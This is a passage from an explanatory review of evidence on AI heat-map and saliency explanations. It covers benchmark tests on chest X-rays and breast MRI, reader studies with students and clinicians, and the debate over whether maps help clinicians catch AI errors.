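Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, though no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy. It also did not help them catch the AI's errors. When a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

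This result applies only partly to saliency maps. In one block of puzzles, the explanation was a text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model. In the other, it was an occlusion map, rather than a gradient map, from a network trained on such puzzles. The figures in the table combine the two blocks, so the rise in confidence may have come mainly from the text.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested the heat maps separately by dividing 100 students into five groups of 20. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four groups all saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a text, an occlusion heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option. These groups solved 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the maps, but it rules out one as large as the benefit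 of the answer itself. Students rated the probabilities clearer than the heat maps, at 4.42 against 3.43 on average.

However, explanations can improve decisions. In a third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. The group with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% versus 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% versus 28%). Cohen and colleagues suggest that text suits verbal problems because it can set out the structure of an argument, which a reader can then check against the question. A heat map only marks places in an image, so the viewer has to supply the argument.

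## Heat maps in medical imaging

Clinicians know what disease looks like on a scan, so they can supply the reasoning that a heat map leaves out better than most people can. But they usually can't test the network that produced the map, and a mistake can harm a patient. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) notes that many large vendors of chest X-ray software already show users where the suspected abnormality is.

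### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers often use heat maps to show where pneumonia is on an X-ray, even when the network has learned only whether it is present. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tests how well this works for eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. The first has 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), with outlines of the affected area. The second has 14,863 images for pneumonia, with boxes around the affected area.

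Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, taken over every possible cut-off between marked and unmarked pixels. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the marked pixels cover. The score is 1 if every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it. For a random map, it is roughly the share of the image that the outline covers.

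| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the known outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray. Only XRAI beat it on both collections. A pneumonia map can therefore look sensible simply because it covers the parts of the lungs where pneumonia usually occurs.

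In a different test, Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights. A method passed if this changed its maps at least as much as its maps of two different X-rays differ from each other. XRAI failed on both collections, while Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both.

Guided backpropagation's pass here is consistent with its failure in 2018. The result here is for a completely random network, and Adebayo and colleagues had also found that randomising the lower layers distorts these maps. The threshold for passing may also be lenient, because chest X-rays look alike, and maps that trace them would look alike too. In any case, guided backpropagation located pneumonia about equally well with trained and random weights.

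Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of maps. XRAI again scored highest, with an SSIM of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad scored lowest, with 0.18 and 0.27. The researchers accept that two networks need not have the same explanation. If the networks use different evidence, faithful maps should differ. But when the maps differ, a software update could move the highlights on a patient's scan without changing the diagnosis.

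Saporta and colleagues compared maps with people. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings on 668 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Three other radiologists then drew their own outlines, which show how closely experts agree. The researchers tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, and used two measures:

- **Overlap** is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. If a map marks 150 pixels, the outline contains 100 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25.
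- **Hit rate** is how often the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the outline. The radiologists marked a single point for this comparison.

Grad-CAM generally did best. Even when Saporta and colleagues counted only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding correctly, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. But Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and filled air spaces (consolidation). The radiologists' own average overlap with the reference did not exceed 0.72 for any finding, because the border of a disease on an X-ray is partly a matter of judgement.

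The overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. But part of this correlation may come from their method. Their analysis of the full data set included the network's errors, and they blanked the map if the predicted probability was below a chosen level, which made the overlap zero.

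### A bad map or different evidence?

Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray suggests that the patient has a pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the area outlined as the pneumothorax. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful map will therefore get a low score for overlap with the outlined area.

Saporta and colleagues give three possible causes of a poor match: a good map of a network that uses the wrong evidence, a bad map of a network that uses the right evidence, or a bad map of a bad network. Saliency maps were meant to reveal the first. They call the second "our nightmare scenario", because a hospital might reject a sound network. The overlap is low in all three cases, so researchers can't use it to distinguish them.

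A good match is ambiguous too, since the average pneumonia box matched the reference boxes fairly well without using any network.

Some of the poor matches probably come from the maps themselves. When software stretches Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this coarseness explains much of the gap, and they found that the overlap was worse for small findings and complicated shapes. The network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices (area under the ROC curve 0.969), but their overlap was only 0.163 and their hit rate 0.357. A catheter is much narrower than a cell, so the brightest pixel could miss it even if the right cell were highlighted.

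This doesn't show that the network used the devices themselves. Only a test on altered images, such as ones with a tube removed, could show whether it did.

### Four ways to delete part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) used deletion tests, which need no outlines, to study a vision transformer that processes an MRI scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. The dataset contained 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The network classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly and detected 53% of the malignant cases. That is too weak for clinical use, but a faithful map should be as accurate for a weak network as for a strong one.

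They tested seven kinds of map. Two show only the transformer's attention, and the other five, which include Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, use gradients. For each map, they removed the highest-ranked patches in steps of 5% and averaged the network's remaining confidence over the whole curve, so a lower score is better. They removed patches in four ways:

- **Black** and **white** patches had values far outside the range of the test scans.
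- **Darkest value** patches had the lowest brightness found in the same scan.
- **Attention masking** left the patch out of the transformer's computation, so nothing had to replace it.

These are the scores for a random order and three of the gradient methods:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
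| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps were hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. Such extreme values probably disrupt the network wherever they appear. With attention masking, all three maps were clearly better than random. A researcher who tried only black patches could have wrongly dismissed all three maps.

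Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their table supports a weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. How patches are removed affects the gap between the maps and a random order much more than it affects the ranking. The paper also gives two scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for another method, GMAR, on what appears to be the same test with attention masking, so small differences should carry little weight.

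A second pitfall is comparing gradient maps, which can explain a single class such as "malignant", with attention maps, which are the same for every class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the better of the two attention maps scored 0.407 (lower is better), so Grad-CAM appeared more faithful. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes to remove the advantage of class-specific maps, its score rose to 0.475, which was worse than the attention map's score and close to random.

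They don't claim that averaging is the best way to make a map neutral between classes, and it may have made Grad-CAM's maps worse. A radiologist who wants to know why the network chose "malignant" rather than "benign" needs the class-specific version anyway. But a direct comparison between that version and an attention map doesn't show that the difference is due to the quality of the method alone.

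The study also shows why a clinician can't choose a method just by looking at its maps. In the malignant example, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' average scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. In scans without a lesion, the two leading methods produced noticeably different maps, although their scores were nearly equal.

### What clinicians decided with the maps

Clinicians often like heat maps. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, even though its maps hardly change with the class being explained. The studies of lay users and students showed that higher ratings need not mean better decisions, so the useful comparison is between clinicians who see only the AI's answer and clinicians who also see a map.

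A May 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% accurate with a network's answer, and 88.5% accurate with the answer and a SmoothGrad map computed from the network. Adding the map therefore raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. When the explanations led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. Arun and colleagues report a similar result from Sayres and colleagues (2019), who found that Integrated Gradients maps did not improve clinicians' grading of diabetic eye disease beyond the improvement from the prediction alone.

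The best evidence for heat maps is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Every radiologist saw the AI's score, and a random half also saw a heat map meant to explain it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map as well.

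The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions in both groups, so the whole gain came from clearing more healthy patients. The published figures imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without the map and 77% with it. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary CT scans.

The maps did not help radiologists catch the AI's errors either. Radiologists overruled 57.7% of its wrong predictions without the map and 50.8% with it. Senoner and colleagues give no statistical test for this difference, and the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The figures suggest that maps may make radiologists accept errors, but do not prove it.

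In a parallel experiment at a Siemens factory, heat maps did help. Workers checking circuit boards overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw heat maps and 86.4% when they didn't. One possible reason is that a worker can look at the highlighted part and see whether a component is missing, while a shadow on an X-ray often stays ambiguous however closely a radiologist looks.

Senoner and colleagues also point out that some earlier studies showed clinicians experts' annotations instead of computed explanations. A correct box drawn by a person may well improve a diagnosis, but that doesn't tell us whether a network's own map would. Even a computed map may help only by showing where to look, which a network trained to draw boxes could also do. Senoner and colleagues' experiment did not compare maps with such a network's boxes.

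Jabbour and colleagues deliberately tested a faulty AI in 2023. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states read written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and made diagnoses. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4% over the baseline. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

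It is unclear from the summary whether the explanations were computed maps or drawn regions, so the result is evidence about explanations in general. It still matters because proponents often defend explanations as a way for clinicians to notice when an AI is wrong.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a February 2026 study, reports a much larger improvement. Three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 CT images when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But they always saw the images without maps first, so the second reading also benefited from the first. A control group that read the images twice without maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from rereading.

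In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each judged ten skin photographs showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its predictions for visible features such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change those predictions to see whether the answer changed. One group also saw saliency maps.

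The group with maps was right 81.7% of the time (49 of 60 answers), and the group without them 75% (45 of 60). The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in favour of the maps. The study therefore leaves open whether maps help. Both groups also had another kind of explanation, so the study can't show what maps would add to the AI's answer alone. The doctors agreed with the AI about equally often with maps (80%) and without (82%). The AI was right on only seven of the ten photographs.

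Together, the reader studies support a modest benefit from heat maps on some tasks, but they don't support the idea that the maps protect clinicians from AI errors. Many developers haven't tested for either effect. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, an April 2026 review, covers 20 studies of AI for bedside scans. Only two showed explanations to clinical users, and none tested whether the users understood them or made different decisions because of them.

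### The case against relying on maps

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods are unlikely to help clinicians decide about individual patients. A heat map shows which area was important, but not what the network found there. If the map highlights part of a lung, the network may have responded to a sign of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. Clinicians tend to assume the network found what they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommends testing models thoroughly on patients inside and outside the hospital where developers trained them, and cautions against requiring explanations for clinical use.

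Babic and colleagues made a parallel argument in the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say that explanations constructed after the fact give people "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better.

Others reply that such explanations can reveal shortcuts before a model reaches patients. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied on position markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues wanted explainable AI to be required before clinical use, nearly the opposite of what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

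The disagreement is smaller if we consider developers and clinicians separately. A developer can compare thousands of maps, notice that many highlight a corner containing a marker, then remove the marker and measure the effect. A clinician sees one map for one patient and has to act. Evidence against maps at the bedside therefore doesn't count against using them in development, nor does finding a shortcut with them justify showing them to clinicians.

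Heat maps have limits even for developers. In X-ray experiments by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, the maps could confirm that a model relied on a hospital tag if someone already suspected it, but they did not reliably reveal unknown flaws. Requiring tests at other hospitals would therefore help patients more than requiring heat maps, because a shortcut based on local markers would probably stop working there.

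### What a clinician may infer from a map

A clinician can reasonably treat a highlighted area as a place to look again. If there is a lesion there, the lesion itself is the evidence for the diagnosis. The map does not independently confirm the AI's answer, because it comes from the same network and can look just as convincing when the answer is wrong. Areas without a highlight may also contain disease, particularly small lesions, which the maps located poorly.

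A heat map that matches the clinician's own reading is not a good reason to trust the network more. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, an October 2026 study, found that experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM maps in 86.7% of evaluations. It warns that agreement with experts can't show that the maps are faithful, and describes the maps as an indicator of plausibility and an aid to communication. The network's measured accuracy on similar patients is a better guide to how far to rely on it. If a clinician needs to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it.

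An odd heat map is not enough reason to reject the AI's answer, because the map itself may be wrong. But a highlight on a chest tube or hospital marker is worth reporting to the software's maintainers, who can test whether the network relies on the tube or marker.
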